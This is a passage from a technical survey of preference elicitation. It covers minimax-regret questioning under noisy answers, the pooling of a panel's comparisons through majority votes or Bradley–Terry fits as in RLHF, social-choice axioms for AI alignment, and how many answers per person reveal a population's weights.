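The simulations tested how well minimax regret recovers weights, so they provide little evidence about how well it chooses from a short list. The hybrid's results may also slightly overstate how well it works, because the researchers tuned its settings in simulation beforehand.

They then added a random error of up to δ to the utility difference in each comparison, so that a simulated respondent could give a wrong answer only when two outcomes were close in utility. Attribute-wise binary search lost the most accuracy as δ grew. The hybrid's error was 30% lower, and both the hybrid and cutting planes stayed within 0.35 of the true weights at δ = 0.1. That distance is up to seven times the target of 0.05, but by the identity above it corresponds to a loss of only about 0.06 out of 1, so a decision can be fairly good even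 when the estimated weights are inaccurate.

### One wrong answer

Member 2 values B at 6.55 and C at 4.5. Suppose they misread the first question and choose C. Their answer restricts t to values below 4/11, which excludes their true weight of 0.55. C is best for every remaining value of t, so the analyst reports a max regret of zero and stops. Member 2 ends up with C, which they value at 2.05 less than B.

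Further questions might not have exposed the mistake. Answers to current-solution queries never contradict earlier ones, so the feasible region never becomes empty and the analyst gets no warning.

If all of a person's answers are correct and their utility is linear, they should choose as predicted whenever all the feasible weights agree on a comparison. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tested this with real evaluators. Their first few answers decided some later comparisons that had been open, and in 16 of 106 such cases (15%) the evaluator chose against the prediction. When one output was at least as good on every component, the error rate was only 0.7%. Slips and non-linear preferences could both have contributed to the difference.

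With an error margin of δ, member 2's mistaken answer implies only that t is at most (4 + δ)/11, so δ must be at least 2.05 to keep the true weight in the region. With a margin that wide, the two correct answers would narrow t only to between 0.18 and 0.89. Margins therefore suit misjudgements between similar outcomes better than they suit misreadings, which can happen however different the outcomes are.

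Sieving also lets errors add up, because each inference may combine several answers. If the multiples in a combination sum to B, the error can reach Bδ. Zilberstein and colleagues cap B to prevent this, but fewer points may then drop out in each round, and the limit on the number of questions is no longer guaranteed.

Bayesian methods keep every weight vector as a possibility and update its probability after each answer. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) combines this with the current-solution strategy. It replaces the largest possible loss against a rival with the expected loss, counting the loss as zero when the rival is worse, and otherwise chooses questions and decides when to stop in the same way.

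A simplified version shows how this helps member 2. Suppose every value of t is equally likely at first and the analyst assumes that 10% of answers are wrong. After member 2 mistakenly answers "C over B", there is still a 16% chance that t is above 4/11. The analyst would now recommend C, but its expected loss against A is 0.64, so the questions continue if the tolerance is below 0.64. Member 2 next compares C with A and correctly chooses A, and the analyst goes back to recommending B.

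In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) get a similar effect without updating probabilities. They sample 4,000 weight vectors and count how many of the respondent's answers each one contradicts. They keep the vectors within two contradictions of the lowest count, so a single mistaken answer doesn't rule out a vector. They stop when all the remaining vectors have the same best option.

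They tested this method on 100 simulated respondents who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, with 1,000 options to choose from. The table shows the average number of questions and, in brackets, how often each method found the respondent's best option.

| Objectives | Minimax regret | Counting contradictions | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 (60%) | 10.7 (100%) | 12.1 (97%) |
| 4 | 7.8 (34%) | 22.2 (100%) | 17.9 (99%) |
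| 5 | 11.9 (34%) | 30.4 (97%) | 26.5 (97%) |
| 6 | 16.7 (28%) | 35.9 (100%) | 35.9 (100%) |

Minimax regret used current-solution queries and treated every answer as certain. A person has a 59% chance of answering five questions without a mistake and a 17% chance of answering 17, so the method's low success rates are not surprising. Those rates may overstate the harm from mistakes, because Escamocher and colleagues counted anything but the best option as a failure, and with 1,000 options the second-best may be almost as good. The other two methods needed two to three times as many questions, because protecting against errors requires some redundancy in the answers. Counting contradictions took about 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 2.6 to 5.5 seconds for the Bayesian method.

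This protection also breaks down as errors become more frequent. In a version with four objectives and 10,000 sampled vectors, counting contradictions always found the best option when up to 15% of answers were wrong, but its success rate fell to 88% when 25% were wrong. The simulated errors were also independent across questions. A respondent who mistakenly thinks more miles travelled is better would make the same error every time, and extra questions would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong weights.

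## What happens when a panel's answers are treated as one person's

Suppose the analyst puts each question to a different member of the panel but keeps a single feasible region, as if one person were answering. The first question still compares B with C. If member 1 answers it, he or she chooses C, which means t must be below 4/11, so the analyst stops and recommends C. If member 2 or 3 answers it instead, the choice is B, and the analyst goes on to compare A with B. The recommendation therefore depends on the order in which the members answer.

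| Order of members | Answers | Recommendation | Reported max regret | Largest actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 2 | C over B | C | 0 | 8.0 (member 3) |
| 2, 1, 3 | B over C, B over A | B | 0 | 2.1 (member 3) |
| 2, 3, 1 | B over C, A over B | A | 0 | 6.0 (member 1) |
| 3, 1, 2 or 3, 2, 1 | B over C, B over A | B | 0 | 2.1 (member 3) |

B wins in three of the six possible orders, C in two and A in one. The reported regret is zero in all six, which would be correct if one person had given those answers.

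The analyst gets no warning that the members disagree, because answers to current-solution queries never contradict earlier ones, whoever gives them. The members disagree about B and C, but once one of them has compared the two, the analyst has no reason to ask the others. If member 2 goes first and says "B over C", the region excludes member 1's weight of 0.2 before member 1 has said anything. The questioning also stops after two answers at most, so at least one member is never asked. Skipping questions with predictable answers saves effort with one respondent, but with a panel those are the questions that would expose a disagreement. Asking all three members the first question would have exposed this one immediately, and questions fixed in advance can reveal much more about a group.

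### Putting all the answers together

If all three members compare every pair of options and the analyst pools the nine answers, the feasible region is empty, because no single t can satisfy both member 1's "C over B" and member 3's "A over B".

No non-negative weights can satisfy both "C over B" and "A over B". Those comparisons require A and C together to be worth more than two copies of B, but A and C add up to (10, 10), while two copies of B add up to (14, 12), which is better on both objectives. A short proof of this kind exists whenever no weights satisfy every comparison in a set of strict comparisons. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, derive it from Gordan's theorem, a standard result about linear inequalities. Their version allows negative weights, so the differences between preferred and rejected options, each multiplied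 by some non-negative number, must cancel exactly. When weights cannot be negative, it is enough that the total has no positive entry. Ruling out negative weights matters here because weights of −1 on both objectives would satisfy both comparisons, although every member wants more of both objectives.

An analyst who believes that one person gave the nine answers will attribute the contradiction to mistakes. With the smallest error allowance that leaves any feasible weight, δ = 1.5, the only such weight is again t = 0.5, so the analyst recommends B and reports zero regret. But member 1 prefers C to B by 1.8 units and member 3 prefers A to B by 2.1, and neither made a mistake. To keep all three members' true weights in the feasible region, δ would have to be 8, and the answers would then narrow t only to between 0.1 and 0.9.

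It is common to assume that a panel's answers come from one person. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work on learning utility functions from comparisons deals with a single preference and treats any disagreement as noise.

The form of the error allowance also affects the result. Vayanos and colleagues limit the total size of a respondent's errors. They argue that excluding very large errors makes this more realistic than an older method that limits only the number of wrong answers. That is sensible for one person, but in a panel a very large "error" may simply come from a member whose weights are far from everyone else's. With the nine answers, the smallest workable total is 3 units, which again gives t = 0.5. Minimising the number of wrong answers instead gives any t between 1/2 and 2/3, which contradicts three of the nine. The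 choice between these methods depends on how people make mistakes when there is a single respondent, but in a panel it determines how much each member's preferences count.

### Majority answers

Another approach is to ask all the members every question and record only the majority's answer. With two objectives, this always produces consistent answers. Any question that trades one objective against the other has a threshold, and members with t above it choose one option while those below it choose the other. If the panel has an odd number of members, the majority always chooses the same option as the median member, who here is member 2. The analyst recommends B after two questions, whatever order the members answer in, and reports a regret of zero, which is correct for member 2. The reported regret does not include the losses of members 1 and 3, and it would stay at zero if their weights were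 more extreme.

With three objectives, a panel may have no such median member. We can illustrate this with a new panel of three and three options that each do well on a single objective, P = (1, 0, 0), Q = (0, 1, 0) and R = (0, 0, 1).

| Member | Weights | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1)/6 | P, Q, R |
| 2 | (1, 3, 2)/6 | Q, R, P |
| 3 | (2, 1, 3)/6 | R, P, Q |

Members 1 and 3 prefer P to Q, members 1 and 2 prefer Q to R, and members 2 and 3 prefer R to P. The majority's answers imply that w₁ > w₂, w₂ > w₃ and w₃ > w₁, which is impossible. Each member is consistent, and the contradiction appears only in the majority's answers. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

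Adaptive questioning can hide the cycle too. Suppose the analyst first asks about P and Q and then compares the winner with the remaining option. P beats Q, and R beats P. These answers imply w₃ > w₁ > w₂, so R is best under every feasible weight vector, and the analyst stops without asking the third question, which would have exposed the contradiction. With the same procedure, starting with Q and R would have led to P, and starting with R and P would have led to Q.

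Even when the majority's answers form a proper ranking, there may be no weights that produce it. The following example is simplified from one in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a compromise S = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) is added to P, Q and R, and the members have weights (10, 2, 1)/13, (2, 10, 1)/13 and (2, 1, 10)/13. Each member has a different favourite among P, Q and R and puts S second. S therefore beats each of the others by two votes to one, and the majority ranking is S, P, Q, R. But S is always worth 1/4, and the largest of three weights that sum to 1 is at least 1/3, so no weight vector puts S first.

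Minimax-regret questioning works badly for this panel. It starts by recommending S, which has the lowest maximum regret, 3/4. If the majority prefers S to P and then S to Q, both w₁ and w₂ must be below 1/4, so w₃ is above 1/2. The analyst concludes that R is the best option, with zero regret. But S has won both of its comparisons, R has not been in any, and a majority would have preferred S to R.

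Some majority answers do point to non-linear preferences. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, describe two driving policies, one comfortable and one fast, and a third that picks one of the two with equal probability. A majority prefers the random mixture to each of the other two. Differences in people's weights cannot explain this. A person with linear utility values the mixture halfway between the two original policies, so anyone who prefers the mixture to one of them must prefer the other policy to that one. If everyone's utility were linear, a majority would have to prefer the fast policy to the comfortable one and a majority would also have to prefer the comfortable policy to the fast one, which is impossible.

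### Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone

Statistical pooling keeps every answer instead of only the majority's. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which says that a person chooses x over y with probability

e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y)).

If two options have equal utility, the respondent is equally likely to choose either. The respondent chooses the better option 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. An analyst fits the model by finding the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. The model is a reasonable description of one respondent's slips, which are more likely when two options are close. It is also standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements, where the comparisons usually come from many people.

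Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what the fitted utilities mean when a panel's answers are treated as one person's. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model, such as who gave them. They prove that the fitted utilities rank the options by Borda count if every pair of options is equally likely to come up and the model can give each option any utility. An option's Borda count is the number of rivals each respondent ranks below it, summed over respondents.

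Ranking the options by fitted utility gives the same order as ranking them by Borda points, which are the number of wins each option has. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An option with a higher utility has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it also has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins.

In the running example, B has four points, A has three and C has two. The best fit puts B 0.47 above A, and A 0.47 above C. Weights of about 0.25 and 0.20 reproduce these differences exactly, which makes t about 0.55. This value is close to member 2's weight, but the match is partly luck because the fit uses only the members' rankings. If member 3's t were 0.7 instead of 0.9, their ranking and the fitted weights would stay the same.

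The fitted weights sum to 0.45, and disagreement among the members keeps that sum small. If they had all agreed on every question, doubling the weights would always have made their answers more probable, so no finite weights would have fit best. Small weights would indicate frequent slips if one person had given all the answers, but in a pooled fit they can equally well indicate a divided panel, and the model does not distinguish between the two.

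Borda counts also depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose someone adds two slightly worse copies of A, at (9.8, 0) and (9.6, 0). The copies add more to A's score than to B's, because all three members rank them below A but member 3 ranks them above B. A now has nine points and B has eight, so a model with free utilities puts A first, although a majority still prefers B to every other option. Bhatia and colleagues list this sensitivity to near-copies as a known defect of Borda, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes pooled preference learning as inheriting Borda's failure to choose an option that beats all others head-to-head. Fitting two weights instead of five free utilities would keep B first here, with t still about 0.55, because the copies add little information about how the objectives trade off.

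Members can also gain by giving false answers. With only one copy of A on the list, A and B tie at six points. Member 3 could break the tie in A's favour by claiming to prefer C to B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues are more concerned about strong preferences held by a minority. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students who are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The grant information bothers most students only slightly and helps a few a great deal, so including it has the higher average utility. But it loses most comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method based only on comparisons can always rank options by average utility, even with unlimited answers, because comparisons do not reveal how much each person cares.

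However, an analyst can detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of possible utilities to each option instead of a single number. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labelling which was which. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in utility when the model was trained on the helpfulness judgements alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and 53% for the two combined. A low figure suggests that people are applying different standards, but it does not show what those standards are or how much weight each has.

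### How a fitted model can overrule everyone

Pooling at least preserves unanimous preferences if the analyst fits a separate utility for each option and every pair is compared equally often. When every member prefers x to y, x has more Borda points, so the model ranks it higher. This guarantee no longer holds when the analyst fits a few reward weights instead.

Suppose the original panel answers two questions. The first offers a gain of 6 on the first objective for a loss of 2 on the second. The other offers the same gain for a loss of 4. Members 2 and 3 accept both offers, and member 1 rejects both. Each question splits the panel two to one, and a Bradley–Terry model fits such a split with a utility difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The fitted weights therefore satisfy

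6w₁ − 2w₂ = 0.69 and 6w₁ − 4w₂ = 0.69,

which gives w₂ = 0. Doubling the loss on the second objective changed nobody's answer, so the fit concludes that the second objective is worthless. It would give up 20 units of the second objective to gain one unit of the first, which all three members would refuse. If the second offer had been a gain of 5 instead of 6, w₂ would have been negative.

More questions would help in this case, but not in every case. Ge and colleagues test pooling methods against two conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's answers form a ranking that some weights can produce, the result is that ranking. They prove that fitting linear weights can violate both conditions even when every voter supplies a complete ranking and every pair counts equally.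 The proof covers Bradley–Terry and many other methods that minimise a convex penalty for disagreeing with voters.

Their counterexample has three options that are far apart, a near-copy of each, and two groups of voters who rank the three in opposite orders. The disputed comparisons between distant options largely determine the fitted weights. All the voters prefer one of the near-copies to its original, but the two are so close that this comparison barely affects the fit, and the fitted weights rank the original higher. Nasipuri and colleagues point out a mistake in one of the proof's weight vectors. Giving the first group a larger second weight corrects it.

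Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the problem more simply in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. When voters disagree, a longer weight vector fits one side better and the other side worse, so disagreement in effect limits the vector's length. Within that limit, the best fit favors comparisons that are common or involve large differences, at the expense of those that are rare or involve small ones.

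They also show that the fit can still violate Pareto optimality with a more flexible reward model, whether a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. This can happen with only three voters and two objectives, even if all the voters' weights are non-negative. In the proof for polynomials, two voters care only about the first objective and one cares only about the second, yet the best fit treats both objectives as harmful.

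Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality if the differences between compared options have equal length and point equally often in every direction. The fit can still violate majority consistency. Balancing the questions this way doesn't combine easily with minimax-regret elicitation, which deliberately concentrates its questions on a few competing options.

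### Rules that keep unanimous and majority preferences

Fitting the weights to the majority's answers, instead of everyone's, restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority's answer to each question and has to produce linear weights. Their proof uses nine options, four objectives and five voters. As with S above, one compromise option beats all the others, but no weights can put it first, so the rule has to rank another option above it. For any such option, there is a panel with the same majorities in which all five voters prefer the compromise to it. The rule gives that panel the same ranking because the majorities are the same, which violates Pareto optimality.

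A rule therefore also needs information about which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues propose one based on Copeland scores, which count how many rivals an option beats by majority. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring option that some weights could put there, given the places already filled and every unanimous preference. A linear program checks each candidate, and the number of programs grows with the square of the number of options. The rule satisfies both conditions, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking can never make that option lose.

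In the running example, B beats two rivals, A beats one and C beats none. Weights with t between 1/2 and 2/3 produce the order B, A, C, so the rule returns that ranking and leaves t uncertain within that range. For the panel with the compromise S, the rule tries S first, but no weights allow that, so it puts P first and S second. The final order is P, S, Q, R, which is exactly member 1's ranking. A rule can therefore satisfy both conditions and still give one member everything they wanted. Another odd feature of the rule is that two panels that each produce the same ranking can produce a different one when combined.

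The rule also assumes that each voter's ranking comes from some linear weights. If everyone preferred an option at (4, 4) to both A and C, no weights would satisfy the unanimous preferences and, as Nasipuri and colleagues note, the rule would return nothing. They suggest adding a correction, called slack, to each option's weighted sum and finding the smallest total slack that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. Because these corrections cannot help score an option that is not yet on the list, a second version also penalises the weights for each comparison they get wrong without the corrections.

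Nasipuri and colleagues compared this version with a linear Bradley–Terry fit on real data, in which groups of five people had each ranked four statements about a policy question. In each trial, they combined 500 questions (2,000 statements) and represented each statement as 768 numbers from a language model.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
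| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Weights with slack and penalties | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Violations of unanimous preferences therefore occur outside constructed examples, although they were rare here. The comparison between the methods somewhat favours the second, because its program directly targets these preferences and the percentages were calculated on the same comparisons used for fitting. A linear model with 768 weights can also reproduce far more rankings than one with two or three objectives.

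## What one or two answers per person reveal about a population

An analyst who expects people to disagree can try to estimate how weights vary across a population, instead of one set that fits everyone. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest total utility, and that two are enough to determine the whole distribution of weights. The proofs assume a large population and randomly chosen questions, so they do not apply directly to minimax-regret elicitation.

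### Average weights from one answer each

Ge and colleagues assume linear utility and give each voter a weight vector of length 1, whose entries can be negative. The analyst does not know how the weights vary from voter to voter but can randomly draw as many voters as needed.

If a voter makes no errors, their choice between x and y depends only on the direction of the difference z = x − y. The analyst draws this direction uniformly at random, independently of who is answering, so the options must include a pair for every direction. The analyst can construct such pairs from hypothetical outcomes, but a short list of real options won't contain them all.

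The average utility of an option x is w̄·x, where w̄ is the mean weight vector, or first moment. So w̄ is enough to rank the options by total utility.

To estimate w̄, the analyst subtracts the rejected option from the chosen one for each answer and averages the results. For a single voter, each difference z has a part that lies along w and a part at right angles to it. The answer depends only on the part along w. The other part is equally likely to point either way, so it cancels out over many questions, and the average points along w. If the entries of z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the average is exactly

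E[z · sign(w·z)] = √(2/π) · w/‖w‖.

Here E is the average over questions, sign(w·z) is +1 if the voter chooses x and −1 if they choose y, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The constant is about 0.80. Ge and colleagues use questions of length 1, which changes only the constant. Averaging over voters too gives the mean of their unit-length weights, multiplied by the same constant.

In the running example, the mean of the three members' unit-length weights is (0.67, 0.57), which corresponds to t = 0.54. The average of their t values is 0.55. The difference comes from the choice of normalisation.

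The method needs many people. Ge and colleagues prove that the number required for an error of ε grows no faster than d/ε². With six objectives, reducing the typical error to 0.05 takes up to about 3,500 people, whereas roughly 50 well-chosen questions could estimate one person's weights that accurately. With 12 people answering one question each, the typical error would be about 0.8, which is large given that the mean has a length of at most 1. A small panel like OPTN's lung committee would do better to ask each member more questions and estimate their weights separately. Ge and colleagues report no experiments.

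### Why this does not contradict the earlier impossibility result

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone cannot always rank options by average utility. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain the problem for a single pair of options, x and y. Two populations can choose x at the same rate and still differ in which option has the higher average utility, unless each person's chance of choosing x increases linearly with the difference in utility.

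Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by further assuming that utility is linear and that every weight vector has the same length, and by asking questions in every direction. Giving the vectors the same length rules out some people caring more than others about the whole decision. Suppose 51% of people slightly prefer x and 49% strongly prefer y. The answers to that question alone show only a narrow majority for x. But a small change to the question would make many of the 51% switch sides, so the answers to similar questions show how weak their preference is.

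The equal lengths are only a convention, so the result provides no evidence that people's preferences really are equally intense.

### Two populations with the same average

The spread of the weights is harder to learn, especially when people make random errors. Suppose someone chooses x over y with probability

(1 + w·z)/2.

A person with w·z = 0 chooses at random, and a person with w·z = 0.8 chooses x 90% of the time. The rule gives valid probabilities only when w·z is between −1 and 1, so it applies only to questions with fairly small stakes.

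Each answer s is +1 for x and −1 for y. For a person with weights w, the average of s is w·z, so the population's average is w̄·z. One answer per person can therefore reveal only the mean weights. Under this rule, any d questions whose differences are linearly independent are enough to find them, because they give d equations for the d mean weights. The questions don't need to cover every direction evenly. The calculation also keeps the length of each person's weight vector, which now shows how consistently they answer. People who answer more randomly have shorter vectors and less influence on the mean.

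Suppose two populations each weigh two objectives. In the unanimous population, everyone has t = 0.5. In the polarised one, half the people have t = 0.1 and half have t = 0.9. The mean is 0.5 in both, so every question splits the two populations in the same proportions. The table shows what happens when the analyst offers a gain of 1 on the first objective for a loss of 1 on the second, which makes w·z equal to 2t − 1.

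| | Unanimous | Polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person accepts | 50% | 10% or 90% |
| Share of the population that accepts | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a person gives the same answer twice | 50% | 82% |
| Average product of a person's two answers | 0 | 0.64 |

Asking each person twice tells the populations apart. If a person's errors on two questions are independent, the average product of their answers is (w·z)(w·z′), where z′ is the difference in the second question. Averaging over the population gives

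E[s·s′] = E[(w·z)(w·z′)].

When the analyst repeats the same question, this is the average of (2t − 1)², which is 0 for the unanimous population and 0.64 for the polarised one. The standard deviation of t is therefore 0 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Asking two different questions can also show whether people who weight one objective highly tend to give another a high or low weight. Together, these averages of products of weights are called the second moment.

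The analyst has to know which two answers came from the same person, because multiplying each person's first answer by someone else's second answer would give an average of 0 in both populations.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, use the same idea without assuming linear utility. They compare how often two people disagree on a question with how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. The gap equals half the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. It is zero in the unanimous population and 32 percentage points in the polarised one, where two people disagree 50% of the time and one person disagrees with themselves 18% of the time.

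An even split can also arise because people find the options too similar to choose between and answer at random when forced to pick. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated questions cannot measure how common this is, but letting people decline to choose can. They tested their methods only on synthetic data. Repeated questions also work less well with people who remember their first answer, because an answer repeated from memory looks like a firm preference. Asking two different questions reduces this risk.

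### When the spread changes the decision

Suppose the options are B = (7, 6) and a new option F = (14, 0). F has a higher average utility than B in both populations, at 7 compared with 6.5. In the unanimous population, everyone gets 7 from F. In the polarised population, half get 1.4 from F and half get 12.6, while everyone gets between 6.1 and 6.9 from B.

Ge and colleagues consider a rule that subtracts α times the standard deviation from the average utility. With α = 0.5, F still scores 7 in the unanimous population and B scores 6.5. In the polarised population, F scores 4.2 and B scores 6.3, so the rule chooses B. Under the linear response rule, one answer per person is not enough to tell which choice is right, but two linked answers are.

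Such rules need more data than total utility does. According to Ge and colleagues' guarantees, halving the error takes about four times as many people for average utility but about 16 times for this rule. Their method can also approximate Nash welfare, which averages the logarithm of utility and so penalises very low utilities. If everyone's utility lies in a known positive range whose maximum is nine times its minimum, the first two moments determine the average logarithm to within 0.17 and the first four to within 0.025.

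### How the conclusions depend on the way people answer

The table shows what an analyst could learn from unlimited respondents. The rows without the linear rule assume unit-length weights and questions in every direction. The Bradley–Terry results also assume that the analyst knows how error rates depend on differences in utility.

| How people answer | One answer each | Two linked answers each |
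|---|---|---|
| Linear rule, (1 + w·z)/2 | Mean only | Mean and second moment only |
| No errors or Bradley–Terry, weights of either sign | Mean but not second moment | Whole distribution |
| No errors, non-negative weights | Whole distribution | Whole distribution |

Ge and colleagues prove that one answer per person cannot identify the second moment. They consider a population in which half the voters have weights near w and half near −w. Every question then splits the population evenly, whatever w is, so the answers cannot show what people disagree about. The example requires some people to want less of what others want more of, which cannot happen in the panel because its weights are non-negative.

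When people make no errors and their weights are non-negative, one answer from each person is enough in principle to recover the distribution of weights. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, study a general choice model that includes this case. The answers to a question show what share of people have weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The shares for boundaries in all directions determine how many more people have weights near w than near −w. If nobody has weights near −w, this difference is the number of people near w.

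With two objectives, someone who makes no errors accepts a gain of 7 on the first for a loss of 3 on the second if t is above 0.3. Everyone in the unanimous population would accept, but only half of the polarised population would. Varying the gain and loss shows what share of people lie above each value of t, even if each person answers only once.

Recovering a distribution this way can turn small errors in the measured shares into large errors in the estimate, so Gautier and Kitamura smooth the estimate to limit them. Their model can also treat a random error as one more unknown that varies between people, but then the questions have to include trade-offs of every size, with no upper limit. The linear rule excludes large trade-offs, which helps explain why it reveals so much less.

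Two error-free answers per person determine the whole distribution, even when weights can be negative. One answer per person can't reveal any feature of the distribution that is the same at w and −w. Multiplying two quantities that each change sign between w and −w gives one that doesn't, so the products of two answers from the same person supply the missing information. But this takes a great deal of data. For the third moment, Ge and colleagues' upper limit on the number of people needed grows roughly with the square of the number of objectives if each person answers three questions, and with the eleventh power if each answers two. These limits may be pessimistic, but they suggest that asking a third question takes much less effort than finding enough people to manage with two.

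Ge and colleagues extend their two-answer result to people who make random errors, except under the linear rule. Under that rule, the chance of any pair of answers depends only on the population's mean and second moment, so two populations that share both cannot be distinguished, however many people answer.

A graded question can replace the second comparison. It asks whether someone strongly prefers x, meaning that w·z is at least some threshold τ between 0 and 1. Ge and colleagues prove that one error-free graded answer per person identifies the whole distribution for almost every τ, and the first two moments for any τ. In the population split between w and −w, half the people report a strong preference when z lies along w, and nobody does when z is at right angles to it. The method assumes that everyone uses the same threshold for "strongly", which may not be true. Ge and colleagues do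 not say how many people it requires. Halpern and colleagues mention that asking people to choose the best of three options, or recording how long they take to answer, could also provide information.

### Why regret-chosen questions fall short

Minimax-regret questions compare the options that matter most for the decision, so they cover few directions. In the running example, the only possible comparisons are A with B, B with C and A with C. Even if all three members answered all three questions correctly, the mean of t could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.68. The analyst could not be sure whether A or B had the higher total utility, because A's total is higher than B's only when the mean is above 2/3. Asking more people the same three questions would give more accurate estimates of the shares, but it would not show where people lie between the thresholds.

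Uneven coverage is easier to correct if the analyst asks about every direction at least occasionally. Gautier and Kitamura's estimator divides each answer's contribution by the estimated density of questions in that direction, so frequent questions do not dominate. This correction cannot make up for directions the analyst never asks about, and it requires the choice of question to be independent of the respondent's weights.

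Adaptive questioning breaks that independence when a person's first answer determines their second question. If the analyst interviews the three members separately, all of them compare B with C, but only members 2 and 3, who choose B, then compare A with B. One of those two chooses A. The analyst would conclude from the second answers alone that half the panel prefers A to B, when the true share is a third.

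Keeping each person's answers linked fixes this mistake. Member 1's choice of C over B implies a preference for B over A, so the analyst can count all three members. But linking the answers gives no information about directions the questions didn't cover.

An analyst could get that information by asking each person two random questions, chosen without looking at any answers, as well as the regret-chosen ones. The random questions would provide data on the population, and the others would help choose a good option for each person. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) used a similar design with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant answered one block of questions chosen by a regret-based method and an equally long block of random ones, with the order of the blocks randomised.

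The random questions also need to be varied enough. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) describes a survey that paired publication venues at random in its first round, and warns that using prior information to choose pairs could introduce bias. Random pairs from a fixed list avoid that bias but cover only the directions between items on the list. To meet Ge and colleagues' conditions, an analyst would have to construct hypothetical outcomes. If one outcome in a random pair is better on every objective, the analyst can fill in the answer without asking.

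An analyst can also use answers to adaptive questions by modelling how they arose. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) applies Bayesian updating to the full sequence of questions and answers. This remains valid when recorded answers determine the next question, as long as the model of how people answer is correct. The system estimates one set of choice probabilities for the whole group, so it does not measure how much respondents' weights differ. A model with separate weights for each person could measure this, but where the questions left gaps, its estimates would depend on the assumed shape of the distribution of weights. *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models* (2021) investigates which such assumptions are weak enough to be plausible but still allow identification when questions have limited variation.

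## Combining individual weight vectors into one

If the analyst interviews each of the three panel members separately and asks enough questions to determine everyone's weights accurately, the interviews produce three weight vectors. The program that optimises the decision requires a single vector, so the analyst still has to combine them.

### The arithmetic mean and total utility

The simplest solution is to average the vectors. Because utility is linear, an option's score under the mean weights is its average utility across the panel, so the option with the highest score also has the highest total utility. In the running example, the mean of t is 0.55 and the analyst picks B. Its total utility is 19.65, compared with 16.5 for A and 13.5 for C.

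Averaging also preserves accuracy, which is one reason Zilberstein and colleagues used it to combine their respondents' heart transplant weights. If every member's estimate is within ε of their true weights, the mean estimate is within ε of the mean of the true weights, because its error is the average of the individual errors and an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. By the same argument as for one person, the panel's average utility then falls short of the best achievable by at most ε times the distance between the two outcome vectors. The mean is often more accurate than this because independent errors partly cancel, though errors that everyone shares, such as misreading the same objective, do not.

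The bound applies to the normalisation in which the analyst measured the error. According to Zilberstein and colleagues, switching between weights that sum to 1 and weights of length 1 can multiply the error by √d. With six objectives (d = 6), an error of 0.05 could become 0.12.

If minimax-regret interviews stop as soon as each member's favourite is clear, the resulting weights are too imprecise to average. The mean of t could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.68, and each of the three options is best somewhere in that range.

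### Harsanyi's theorem and its critics

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. He assumed that the preferences of each member and of the group satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. The weights in this sum determine how much each member counts, and are called "multipliers" here to distinguish them from reward weights. If the group also never goes against a unanimous preference, the multipliers can all be non-negative.

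In the linear model, a group with t = 0.95 would accept a loss of 10 on the second objective for a gain of 1 on the first, which all three members would refuse. The group's t must lie between 0.2 and 0.9, the lowest and highest values in the panel, or the group will overrule every member on some trade-off. The values in this range are exactly the weighted averages of the members' weights. With more objectives, Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, similarly shows that weights that respect unanimity on every possible trade-off must be a non-negative combination of the members' weights.

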